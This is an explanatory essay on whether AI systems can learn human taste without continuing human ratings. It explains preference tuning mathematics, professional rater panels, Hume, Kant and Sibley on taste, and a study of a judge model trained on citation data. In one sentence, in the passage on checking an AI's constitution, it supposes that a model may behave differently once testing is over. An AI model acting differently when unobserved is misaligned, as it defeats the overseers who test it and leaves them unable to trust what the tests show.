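# Whether AI systems can match human taste and judgement without ongoing human feedback

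## How AI models are tuned to human preferences, and what matching human taste would mean

Preference tuning is a stage of AI training in which developers ask people to compare a model's outputs, then adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and developers of image generators use it too. The method exists because some qualities are easy to recognise but hard to specify. For example, no program can check whether a poem is good in the way it can check whether a sum is right.

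Taste is the ability to tell better from worse where no rule or test settles the matter, and to choose accordingly. People who build and study AI disagree about whether a system can match human taste without people continually correcting it. Some argue that a system can learn taste only from human ratings, that it will always need new ones, and that even then it will never fully match human judgement. Others think systems can learn taste from judgements people have already made, such as reviews or editors' choices of what to publish. Still others think tuning to ratings is what makes AI output bland.

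### From raw text to a tuned model

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text and does little else. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on social services and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

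Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers continue the same next-word training, but on examples of good answers to requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, whose training method became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose work included writing example answers, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers of this kind. The model gets better at reproducing the features of good answers, word by word. But nobody rates answers at this stage, so it gets no information about which answers to avoid or which of two acceptable answers is better.

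Preference tuning supplies that information about whole responses. Current training involves more than these three steps. Developers go through several rounds and add reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the answer. A program can't check answers to questions of taste in this way, so the training signal for them has to come from somewhere else.

### One comparison, followed through

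Suppose a developer wants a model to write better short poems. Given a prompt for four lines about a goldfish, the model writes two versions, A and B. A rater (a person the developer asks to compare or score outputs) reads both and picks A.

Lambert describes interfaces that let raters record their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. Developers often reduce this rating to a simple choice between the two before training on it, so the training data doesn't include how strong the preference was or the rater's reasons for it. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons at a time by having raters rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

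The developer now fits a reward model, a model trained on ratings to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that puts out a single number, so that every poem gets a score, *r*. To turn scores into predictions, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a strength, and the chance that A wins is A's share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives

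P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If poem A scores 1.2 and poem B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 comes to 73%.

Fitting works by penalising bad predictions. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The rater chose A, so the penalty here is about 0.31. If the rater had chosen B, it would have been about 1.31. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty over all the comparisons, which for InstructGPT covered 33,000 prompts. One rater's pick therefore pushes the scores of these two poems slightly further apart and also shifts the scores of other poems that share their features.

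The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons therefore show which of two poems is better, but not whether either is good. Lambert notes that the winning response in a pair is often just the less bad one. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point separately, and they used the average score of answers written by their contractors.

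A single score also cannot represent divided opinion. If half the raters want rhyme and the other half hate it, the best-fitting scores for a rhymed and an unrhymed poem are equal, as they would be for two poems that everyone found equally good.

Once the reward model is ready, the raters can go home. The language model writes poems in reply to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring poems become more likely. For InstructGPT this stage ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The algorithm tries to maximise

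expected reward − β × distance from the starting model

The expected reward is the average score the reward model gives to the model's outputs. The distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, which is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. β sets how strongly training penalises this distance. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, and optimising its score without a limit leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

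Lambert derives the model that would maximise this quantity exactly. Its probability for each output is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model could write only goldfish poems A and B, and was equally likely to write either. With β at 1, the ideal tuned model writes A 73% of the time, which matches the reward model's prediction for the share of raters who would choose A. With β at 0.1, it writes A more than 99.99% of the time, although the ratings are the same and 27% of raters would prefer B. The developer chooses β, and that choice partly determines how often the model produces what a minority prefers.

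*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that reverses this derivation and so needs no separate reward model. A poem's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model. The developer puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the formula predicts the raters' choices, without using reinforcement learning.

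This mathematics applies to more than words. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Vision Models with Human Aesthetics in Retrieval*, used the same objective to make an image-search model return better-looking pictures. They took their training preferences from existing models that score images. This is an example of AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace human ratings.

Developers seldom tune a model only once. Ouyang and colleagues point out that they can collect new comparisons of the latest model's outputs, fit a new reward model and tune again, and Meta gathered preference data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Lambert explains that models differ in how they write, so ratings are most useful when they concern outputs from the model in training or a close relative of it. Developers therefore have a reason to collect new ratings even if human taste stays the same,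 because the old comparisons are about poems the model no longer writes. This reason no longer applies once they stop training the model.

### Panels of professional raters

OpenAI's contractors in 2022 were generalists who had passed a screening test. For creative work, companies now also recruit professionals in the field. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* (August 2026) describes several of these companies. Surge, which supplies leading AI laboratories with human judgements for training, works with poets and other published writers. In the article's illustration, ten poets each read pairs of AI-generated poems side by side, rating and commenting on both. Designers do the same with two homepage layouts, and architects pick the best material for an east-facing wall. Contra, a hiring platform for creative workers, opened a division this year that connects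 its network of more than 1.7 million people with developers seeking expert opinions. Its chief executive, Ben Huffman, says that people at the high end of their fields can earn around $50 to $250 an hour this way.

There may be further layers of review above the raters. Nick Heiner, who runs Surge's work on training environments, describes arrangements in which one set of experts does the original work and another set reviews it. Sometimes another mechanism checks the reviewers, and those who review badly go back down a level. Someone who isn't named in the data has to decide what counts as a bad review, and where no test can settle that, the decision is also a matter of taste.

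The person who designs the task also influences the model. That person writes the instructions, decides which qualities raters should prioritise, sets the criteria for hiring experts and gives some people's choices more weight than others'. The designer also chooses whether raters see two layouts side by side or in a carousel. Heiner counts the taste of the production lead and of the people managing the experts as part of what goes into the model. The laboratory that bought the data then applies its own idea of what is good.

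Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that how developers should select raters, instruct them, validate their answers and combine those answers depends on what the raters are for. For example, if a panel's job is to extend the developer's own taste in poetry to more poems than the developer has time to read, it makes sense to drop a member who keeps disagreeing with the developer. If its job is to provide evidence about which poems are good, the developer should hire for expertise and should not overrule the experts merely because they dissent. If the panel instead has authority as a small body that represents the reading public, the developer should draw it at random from readers and should not treat disagreement within it as a sign that something went wrong.

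Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension, and good evidence supports this. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a rough cut-off for applicants to the labelling panel. A model trained on such a panel's labels learns the judgements its members were hired to give, which may differ from their own tastes.

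### Three things that "matching" can mean

Saying that a model matches human taste may mean that it predicts people's verdicts. Reward models are trained to do this, and researchers can test them on choices left out of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters in a group left out of training 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so no model that gives one answer per comparison could match all of their choices. The comparisons behind the two measurements may differ, but on this evidence a reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's opinion would have.

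Zhang and colleagues designed their test to account for disagreement between people. They took 150 image searches, showed people two groups of results for each, and collected 30 votes on every comparison. A model gets credit for matching the majority, and it gets less credit when the vote is closer. A unanimous vote has a weight of 1, a vote of 24 to 6 has a weight of 0.6, and an even split has a weight of 0. This is fair to the model, since an even split has no majority to match, but it also means that the test provides the least information about cases where people's tastes differ most.

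Matching can also mean producing work that people prefer. To test this, people are shown two pieces without being told the source of either, and their preferences are counted. Raters preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. A win rate depends on the opponent, and GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so comparing this 85% with the roughly 70% for prediction doesn't show that the system was better at writing than at judging. To match good poets in this sense, a model's poems would have to be preferred to theirs about half the time.

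A model can be good at predicting which writing people will prefer but bad at producing it, or the reverse. People and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which Lambert calls a core intuition of the field. A reward model might rank a thousand dull poems exactly as readers would, even though none of them is good. A model trained only on excellent poems might write well but predict poorly which of two poems a particular group of readers would choose.

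In the most demanding sense, matching human taste means holding a standard of one's own. A good critic can judge a popular poem to be the worse one, explain why, and give the same verdict next month to a less friendly audience. A system would come close to this if it chose consistently in cases no rater had covered, could stand by a choice against the majority, and gave the reasons that actually drove its choices. Predicting someone else's choices doesn't require sharing their standard. A poet whom a developer pays to choose as the developer would can do the job perfectly and dislike every winner. A reward model is in a similar position because its training counts any departure from the raters' choices as an error, including one that a good critic would defend.

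People in the industry switch between these senses without saying so. Edwin Chen, Surge's chief executive, told Fast Company that training for taste means teaching models "what they care about", which sounds like giving models a standard of their own. Surge's side-by-side comparisons can show whether a model predicts what experts choose or produces what they prefer, but they are much weaker evidence about what, if anything, the model cares about.

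### Three claims about where taste comes from

The argument that AI will always need human feedback contains three claims of increasing strength, though people usually present them as one.

The source claim is that human responses set the standard of taste, so a system must get that standard from human data at some point. The data need not be ratings, since old reviews, anthologies and sales figures are also human data. Someone who thinks a system can learn taste entirely from such records therefore accepts the source claim. Denying it means believing that a system could work out what is beautiful or funny with no evidence of how people respond to anything.

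The continuing-feedback claim is that a system which stops receiving new human judgements will fall behind human taste. This doesn't follow from the source claim, because a standard can come wholly from people and still stay fixed, or change in ways that a well-informed observer could predict. For example, anyone who wants to write good Latin prose must learn the standard from Roman authors. Those authors died many centuries ago, yet today's students of Latin don't fall further behind each year. The continuing-feedback claim also requires that taste keeps changing and that past judgements are a poor guide to the changes.

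The permanent-gap claim is that no amount of human feedback will make a system fully match human taste. This can be false even if the continuing-feedback claim is true. A clock that loses a minute a day needs regular resetting, but it shows the right time just after each reset. A model could likewise drift whenever the ratings stopped and match human taste again whenever they resumed. A permanent gap also does not imply a need for continuing feedback. A system might stop some way short of human taste and stay there whether or not people kept rating its outputs.

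The people Fast Company interviewed accept some of these claims without accepting others. Chen rejects a permanent gap and thinks models with taste will arrive "very soon". Heiner, at the same company, still expects to keep experts in the process, because if AI exists to serve people, then people have to keep saying what they want from it. This is an argument about who should decide, and a developer could accept it even if a model would get no worse without further feedback. Huffman thinks it is impossible to give a model taste. Surge and Contra both sell human judgements, so both have a commercial interest in continuing demand for feedback, though only Huffman predicts that the feedback will never be enough.

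How plausible a permanent gap looks also depends on the kind of matching. Huffman accepts that models' outputs improve when they train on people's preferences, but he says models will never make something new that resonates with people because they "just don't have a pulse". If that is a good reason, it counts against a model producing original work, and perhaps against it having a standard of its own, but not against it predicting what people will choose.

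## The case that AI needs human feedback for good

The argument that AI will always need human feedback starts from the idea that a poem or a layout is good because of how people respond to it. According to the argument, no rule can predict those responses, so developers have to collect them from people, and they have to keep collecting them because the responses change. If these premises are true, AI will always need human feedback. The claim that AI will never match human taste, even with feedback, needs a further premise, usually that models lack something, such as a body or feelings, that no number of ratings can supply.

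Much of the best support for these premises comes from philosophers who had no machines in mind. So do some of the best objections.

### Good taste depends on human responses

The classic case for tying taste to human responses comes from Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume agrees with the popular opinion that beauty exists in the mind of the person looking and isn't a quality of the object. But he denies that everyone's taste is therefore equally right and that it is pointless to argue. He thinks nobody takes seriously a reader who puts the minor poet John Ogilby on a level with Milton, which he finds as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

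He explains how a feeling can be mistaken by comparing beauty with colour. Even if colour is only a "phantasm of the senses", people still speak of an object's true colour, and they mean the colour it appears to have in daylight to someone with healthy eyes. A person with jaundice doesn't get a say. In the same way, the true standard of beauty comes from people whose faculties are in good order. Philosophers now call properties of this kind response-dependent, and a simple account of beauty along these lines would be

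x is beautiful if and only if suitable judges, in suitable conditions, would take pleasure in x

Being funny fits the same pattern, with amusement in place of pleasure. By contrast, a figure with four equal sides and four right angles would be square even if everyone saw it as a circle.

Hume thinks a good judge of art has good sense, a delicate imagination, practice in the art, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. By delicacy he means the ability to notice small things, and he illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics, who he thinks are rare.

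Hume also says that a critic should be calm and attentive and should go through a work more than once, because a first reading brings "a flutter or hurry of thought" and because florid writing often pleases at first and then loses its appeal. By these criteria, much preference data is weak evidence about taste, however much of it a developer buys, because a rater who reads two poems once each and picks one may have recorded only a first impression.

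If Hume is right, the source claim is true, but his account doesn't show that anyone has to keep asking people. The definition above is about what judges *would* enjoy, and we can sometimes know how people would respond without asking them. An optician who knows a patient's type of colour blindness can say which colours the patient will confuse without testing every pair. Someone who understood readers well enough might likewise know how they would respond to a new poem.

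A generation later, Kant raised a different difficulty in *The Critique of Judgement*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, he held that a judgement of taste must rest on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure and must also claim to hold for everyone. He denied that this claim could rest on "a collection of votes". If a hundred people praise a poem that a reader doesn't enjoy, he may begin to doubt his own taste or pretend to like the poem, but their praise can't prove to him that it is beautiful, because he has to find that out by reading it.

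In Kant's example, a person can compare her own pleasure in tulips with what others say about them and conclude that all tulips are beautiful. Kant calls this generalisation a logical judgement. Only someone who looks at a particular tulip and takes pleasure in it makes a judgement of taste. A reward model's score for a new poem closely resembles the generalisation, since it comes from other people's verdicts on other poems.

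Kant therefore supports one part of the case for human feedback and weakens another. If matching human taste means having a standard of one's own, his view implies that a model can never acquire one from ratings alone. But if votes can't establish that a poem is beautiful, collecting more of them is a poor way to find out whether it is. Hume's joint verdict is much closer to a vote, though only a few people are qualified to take part. Anyone who cites both philosophers in support of continued sampling has to explain which of them is wrong about whether votes can establish beauty.

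In *Autonomy and Community in Kant's Theory of Taste*, Williams discusses Kant's example of a young poet who won't let the public or his friends talk him out of admiring his own poem. The poet changes his mind later, once practice has sharpened his judgement. Williams argues that judging for oneself in the full sense requires belonging to a community whose members exchange reasons and aim at agreement. On this reading of Kant, someone who calls a poem beautiful invites others to judge it for themselves rather than copy the verdict.

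If Williams is right about what taste involves, a system cut off from people would lose not only data but also its place in the conversation in which people exercise taste. This is a better argument for continuing human involvement than anything in Hume. It doesn't obviously favour preference tuning, however, because the model is trained to copy a rater's choice between two poems and can't respond to it.

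### No rule gives the responses in advance

Hume thought the rules of good writing were only generalisations about what has pleased people. If readers enjoyed something that critics listed as a fault, the rule was mistaken. Kant agreed that rules can't settle judgements of taste. A cook can list every ingredient of a dish and point out that the diner likes each one, but the diner will still judge the dish by tasting it.

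In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) argued that no plain description of a vase, however full, is enough to establish that it is delicate. Anyone with normal eyesight can check that a vase is pale pink or slightly curved, but applying terms such as "graceful" and "delicate" takes some sensitivity. It therefore always makes sense to hear the whole plain description and still wonder whether the vase is delicate. "Lazy" works differently, because if someone keeps leaving work unfinished and enough similar facts pile up, a person who still won't call them lazy hasn't understood the word.

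One reason is that the same features go with very different qualities. Pale colours and slim lines are typical of delicate things, but also of insipid ones. Regular metre gives one poem its strength and makes another monotonous. A failed painting in the manner of Degas may resemble a successful one more closely than either resembles a good Fragonard. Sibley allowed that descriptions can rule things out, so a picture made only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey can't be garish. But he argued that nobody could state the conditions that make a picture delicate, even with a sample of every shade to point to, because the colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. He denied that the problem was a shortage of words or mere complexity.

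This helps to explain why developers turned to raters when they wanted models to write better poems. It doesn't follow that they must keep doing so, because rules and raters aren't the only options. Sibley showed, at most, that nobody can write down conditions for gracefulness, and preference tuning doesn't require anyone to. It adjusts a model to fit examples, and Sibley thought that people acquire taste from examples too. Adults show a child roses and autumn woods, and tell her that a piece of music is skipping or dawdling. Critics do much the same for grown-ups when they point to a patch of colour or try one metaphor after another. Sibley also held that a thing's grace ultimately depends on plain features such as its lines and colours. If so, a learner has something to pick up, even if nobody can express it as a rule.

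Sibley did consider a learner of roughly this kind, a man who has no sensitivity to qualities such as delicacy and wants to hide it. By careful observation, the man forms generalisations about what people call delicate, and he often says the right thing. In Sibley's view, he has guessed that the vase is delicate but hasn't seen that it is. A small change in the object could make his generalisations fail, and he wouldn't notice if other people called a clumsy vase delicate and made up an explanation. He would also have no more reason of his own to choose graceful things than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places.

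A reward model is in much the same position as this man. Sibley complains that the man's guesses are unreliable, which can be tested. OpenAI's reward models predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's opinion would have, so guessing from past examples can work better than Sibley expected, at least on the ordinary requests that made up most of that data. Sibley also complains that the man doesn't see what he is talking about, and this complaint would still apply if he never made a mistake. It is relevant to whether a model could have a standard of its own, but not to how well it predicts what people will choose.

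Sibley's writing about children offers a better argument that AI needs human feedback. A child claps and skips to music before anyone teaches her to, and Sibley thought that "without this natural tendency our training would get nowhere". Teaching by example works because the learner already responds to the examples. If a model has no such responses, it may be getting the lessons without the tendency they are meant to train. But this would be a reason to expect a permanent gap, which more ratings would not close.

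Sibley also distinguished taste, which he meant as an ability to notice things, from personal liking. A rater who picks poem A over poem B records a preference but not what he noticed. By Sibley's account, a critic's paragraph on why a line works would teach more than a thousand such choices. The poets who work for Surge comment on the poems as well as rating them, which is closer to the teaching Sibley describes.

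### Taste changes

Hume offers little support for the premise that taste changes. He thought poetry lasted better than philosophy or science. Other thinkers had displaced Aristotle, Epicurus and Descartes, but people still admired Virgil and Terence, and Homer still pleased readers in Paris and London as he had in Athens and Rome. If the standard of taste holds for two thousand years, one good sample of human judgements should be enough for an AI to learn it. Kant wrote that taste, more than any other ability, needs examples that have stayed in esteem the longest. In a footnote earlier in the same book, he even recommended that literary models be in a dead language, so that their words couldn't go out of fashion.

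Both philosophers still left room for change. Kant's advice makes sense only because living languages shift, so that a dignified phrase in one century sounds vulgar in another. Hume admitted that French and English audiences didn't enjoy Terence's *Andria*, in which the woman at the centre of the plot never appears on stage, and he thought comedy generally doesn't transfer easily between countries and periods. He also held that when ideas of decency change, a passage that once seemed harmless can become a real flaw in a poem. He expected some differences even among good judges that nobody could settle. For example, a reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

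If Hume is right that readers favour Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty, someone who knows a reader's age can make a fair guess at the reader's favourite without continuing to check. The case for continuing feedback depends on tastes changing in ways that are harder to predict.

Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* that the way people interpret art in museums isn't innate. Disciplines such as art history and criticism developed it over time, and new kinds of art have repeatedly changed it. They expect AI to change it again. A model trained before such a change would have learned from people who judged art differently.

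AI could also change taste by becoming good at matching it. Ben Blumenrose, a designer and investor, told Fast Company that he can still recognise many AI-made websites by their floating dashboards and endless gradients, but he expects this to become very hard within six months to a year. He predicts that designers will respond with obsessive, elaborate sites that express something personal. At his firm, Designer Fund, people say "AI would never" about a choice so odd or seemingly wrong that only a human designer would make it. If he is right, people move away from a style partly because models have made it common, and ratings collected before then can't reflect that reaction.

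This seems to me the best reason to think that old judgements go stale, although it has limits.

A system could learn that people tire of whatever they see everywhere, and could avoid gradients in web design once they had become common. Predicting what people will like instead is much harder. Even then, the evidence needn't come from raters, because new websites, reviews and sales figures would show how taste had changed.

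It also matters whose responses set the standard. If "graceful" means whatever would please today's good judges, a model trained today and never updated would still be right about what is graceful even if their grandchildren preferred something else, though it would seem old-fashioned. If the word means whatever would please good judges at any given time, the same model gradually becomes wrong as tastes change. The second meaning better suits a company that wants to please its current customers, because it needs to keep up with them. Someone who wants a model to preserve the taste of a particular period doesn't need to keep up with later tastes.

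### The argument as people make it now

Huffman told Fast Company that people need to stay in the loop for any creative work with multiple definitions of good, and that he expects expert evaluation to become a huge job category. Contra and Surge both profit from such work, though their reasons may still be good. But disagreement about what counts as good design doesn't show that a model needs endless retraining. Even a designer with good taste has to ask a new client what they want.

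Heiner argues for keeping experts in the process because people should have authority over what AI does for them. Even if a forecaster could predict every town election without error, the town would still hold elections, because voting is how residents make the decision. No technical advance could make this argument obsolete, which is its great advantage over the others. But having authority over AI means being able to set its aims and reject what it does. A poet paid by a company to choose between two poems under someone else's instructions has very little of that authority.

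A related argument applies to an AI's constitution, the written principles that a developer trains a model to follow. A value is a human value only if people hold it. If a model wrote its own constitution and nobody would endorse it, even after careful thought, it wouldn't express human values, however intelligent the model was. People may still describe their values poorly when rushed, so a more careful procedure would have selected people discuss a series of questions. The AI would use their answers to draft a constitution, with examples of how it would act on the draft, and the people would then criticise it. The AI could point out where a criticism contradicted something they had said earlier.

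Even if a committee's reaction is a fact about the world that a good enough model could predict without a meeting, someone still has to check the model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what people actually say. They would need to repeat the comparison from time to time, since values may change and a model may behave differently once testing is over.

The same reasoning applies to taste, and it makes a strong case for human checks. However, checking a model is different from teaching it. People might have to keep testing a model's taste long after it stops needing their judgements to improve, just as an auditor has to come back every year even if the company's accounts are always correct. The tests would take far fewer people than training did.

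Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, argue that human feedback explains much of the success of language models. They call a system a "centaur" if it merges an algorithm with human intuition, so that people's input changes the model's own parameters, as happens in preference tuning. Following the psychologists Herbert Simon and Daniel Kahneman, they treat intuition as unconscious pattern recognition, based on experience that people find hard to put into words. They therefore doubt that training on written chains of reasoning is enough, since people write those consciously and to explain. If taste is a kind of intuition, this explains well why a model can learn things from ratings that it can't learn from a style guide.

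Their most interesting evidence comes from a system that Saghafian's laboratory worked on with the Mayo Clinic to reduce transplant patients' risk of having to return to hospital. Even the best expert did much worse than the algorithm, but combining the algorithm with the experts' intuition worked better than using the algorithm alone. If taste works the same way, human feedback could still be useful after models surpass the people who give it.

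The comparison with taste is shaky, though, because a hospital eventually learns whether a patient came back, and so can find out how much weight an expert's intuition deserves, while a poem has no comparable outcome to check. Saghafian and Idan also accept that intuition is trustworthy only when it comes from long experience in a fairly stable environment with reliable feedback. If taste changes so fast that developers must constantly sample it, experts' intuitions about it are less trustworthy because the environment isn't very stable. The past success of human feedback also doesn't show whether it must continue, since people can benefit from lessons that end.

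The psychologist Adam Mastroianni makes the most pessimistic case, in Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*. He distinguishes objective intelligence, which deals with problems that have clear answers, from subjective intelligence, which deals with questions such as how to live a good life. He thinks developers can train and test only the first kind. He says good writing needs both, because readers draw on their own experiences to turn words into a feeling, and a computer can read the words but can't have the feeling.

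*Why We Like Things* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the critic Celine Nguyen's estimate, based on a copyright settlement, that Anthropic's models have "read" at least 482,460 books. She still prefers the stories of Lydia Davis and Jessi Jezewska Stevens, who have almost certainly read fewer, to anything Claude Opus 4.8 has written. This is one reader's experience, and it concerns writing stories, so it doesn't show whether the model could pick the better of two. But it suggests that good writers don't get their ability from the sheer quantity of text they read.

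Mastroianni's second reason is that nobody can measure what is wrong with AI writing, so developers can't reduce it. Preference tuning is a fairly direct answer, since raters' choices alone give training a number to reduce. Mastroianni could reasonably reply that this number measures agreement with raters rather than the quality of the writing, but would then be giving up the claim that there is nothing to measure and relying on the cookbook argument instead.

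Even if Mastroianni's cookbook argument is sound, it doesn't support a need for continuing feedback. Ratings are further reports from people who have tasted the meal, so a model with unlimited ratings would have a longer cookbook but still wouldn't have tasted anything. The argument instead supports the claim that the gap between AI and human judgement is permanent, and it suggests that paying for more ratings is unlikely to close it. It also assumes that good judgement requires having the relevant feelings, but a system might predict readers' feelings well without sharing them.

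Mastroianni's account of his own education fits badly with the claim that nobody can train subjective intelligence. He says that any taste he has comes from five years of boring his doctoral adviser. Bad ideas bored the adviser at once, passable ones took a few hours, and the best haven't bored him yet. These human judgements followed no rule that anyone could state, yet they changed what Mastroianni produced. Unlike a model, he had a life of his own to connect them to, and he went on living among other people afterwards. But he also says the lessons end naturally, when the student starts getting bored before the adviser does.

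## The case that AI can learn taste from judgements people have already made

People leave many records of their judgements. Critics review novels, editors turn manuscripts down, anthologists keep some poems and leave out others, and scientists cite some papers far more than others. If taste is a pattern in these judgements, a model could learn it from the records, and developers wouldn't need to hire raters. People who hold this view accept that AI gets its taste from human judgements, but they deny that anyone has to keep asking people to compare outputs, and they see no reason for a permanent gap between AI and human taste.

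### Taste as a pattern

Edwin Chen of Surge argues from his company's experience teaching models qualities that people had thought were intrinsically human, such as creativity and serendipity. He says the models get better at all of them every few months, and he told Fast Company that these qualities "just turn out to be patterns the models can learn". He offers no measurements, and models could improve steadily and still level off below human taste. Still, anyone who claims that some part of taste can't be learned should be able to say which part, and why it differs from the parts that models have already learned.

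Chen supports only half of the case, though. He thinks developers have to teach taste, and he disagrees with people in the industry who expect a model that does well on rubrics and popular benchmarks to reason its way to tasteful work. But Surge teaches taste mainly by collecting new ratings. If taste is a learnable pattern, models could also learn it from things people made or chose for other reasons. Krea, which makes image and video generators, has gathered millions of references for film angles, printing techniques and architectural materials to train on, although it also gets feedback from the architecture firm Henning Larsen. Developers can similarly fine-tune a language model on an author's published books.

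Another argument for this view comes from Hume, whose description of a good critic fits a language model surprisingly well. Hume wanted critics with practice and wide experience of comparing works, and a model trains on more poems, novels and reviews than anyone could read in a lifetime. He also wanted critics to be free of prejudice and sensitive to fine detail, which he called delicacy. A model has no friends or rivals among writers, and it can detect slight differences in diction and rhythm. It may feel no pleasure in a poem, but its training text contains plenty of evidence of what pleases people, such as which poems they quote and which novels they praise. Its verdicts would then be a kind of statistical approximation of the joint verdict of good critics, which Hume took as the standard of taste.

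Hume thought good critics were rare, though, and most text on the web comes from everyone else. A model that learns to predict all of it learns what people in general say about poems, including their prejudices. A critic also adds her own verdict to the record, whereas the model in this argument only passes on other people's verdicts, so it could not have set the standard. The comparison between model and critic therefore works best if matching human taste means predicting people's verdicts. Even then, pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word, not for picking the better poem, so the model may have seen all the evidence without learning to use it.

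### A judge trained on citations

Researchers can test whether AI can learn taste from past judgements by training a model directly on them. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for research papers in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they treat citations as the research community's verdict on a paper. They define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it can expect over all future years, but they measured it by the number it had received so far.

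The researchers started with 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024. Raw citation counts would have favoured older papers and busier fields, so they paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the one with more citations as the better paper. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualified, but a pair with 100 and 80 didn't. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them from physics.

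The model is given the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out some reasoning and picks one of them. It gets a reward of 1 if it picks the paper with more citations and 0 if it doesn't. It makes eight attempts at each pair, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average. This reinforces reasoning that tends to lead to the right pick, without anyone telling the model what makes a paper good.

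Tong and colleagues tested each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model was right both times. A model that always named the first paper would score 0%, and one that guessed at random each time would score 25%. The test is strict, but part of any improvement may come from answering more consistently. The table shows results for the larger of their two main judges, built on a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

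| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention to papers | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

More training data and larger models both helped. After training, the smallest model in the older Qwen2.5 family reached 61.9% accuracy on the main test, and the largest reached 81.5%.

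GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. The trained judge's lead is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be luck, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science. GPT-5.4's score may mean that a model can learn much of this taste just from training on a wide range of text, as the argument from Hume suggests. But its training data may also have included some of these papers and later work citing them, which would have shown which ones had done well.

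The most impressive result in the table is that the judge usually preferred the same papers as conference reviewers. It had never trained on review scores, and reviewers score a submission before it has had much time to collect citations. The training also carried over between fields. A version trained only on computer science still improved in mathematics and physics, and its accuracy over all fields rose from 69.7% to 76.4%.

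However, the tests left out close calls. In the main test, the papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations, and the less-cited paper had at most half as many as the other. The conference papers came from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, with a typical gap of about six points on a ten-point scale. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether AI can choose between two ideas that both look good, which is how an experienced researcher earns a reputation for taste.

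Tong and colleagues hired no raters for this training. But each citation is a researcher's decision to mention one paper and leave out others, so the judge learned from a very large number of human decisions. The experiment supports the source claim and counts against the idea that the human data must come from people who are asked for their opinion.

### Merit, fashion and prestige

A paper may get cited because it is good, but also because its subject is crowded, its authors are famous or many researchers need a reference for a standard method. In one of the study's examples, the judge correctly preferred a paper on an optimisation algorithm to one on generating training data, on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer in a fast-moving field. That is a sensible basis for forecasting citations, but a much weaker guide to which paper is better.

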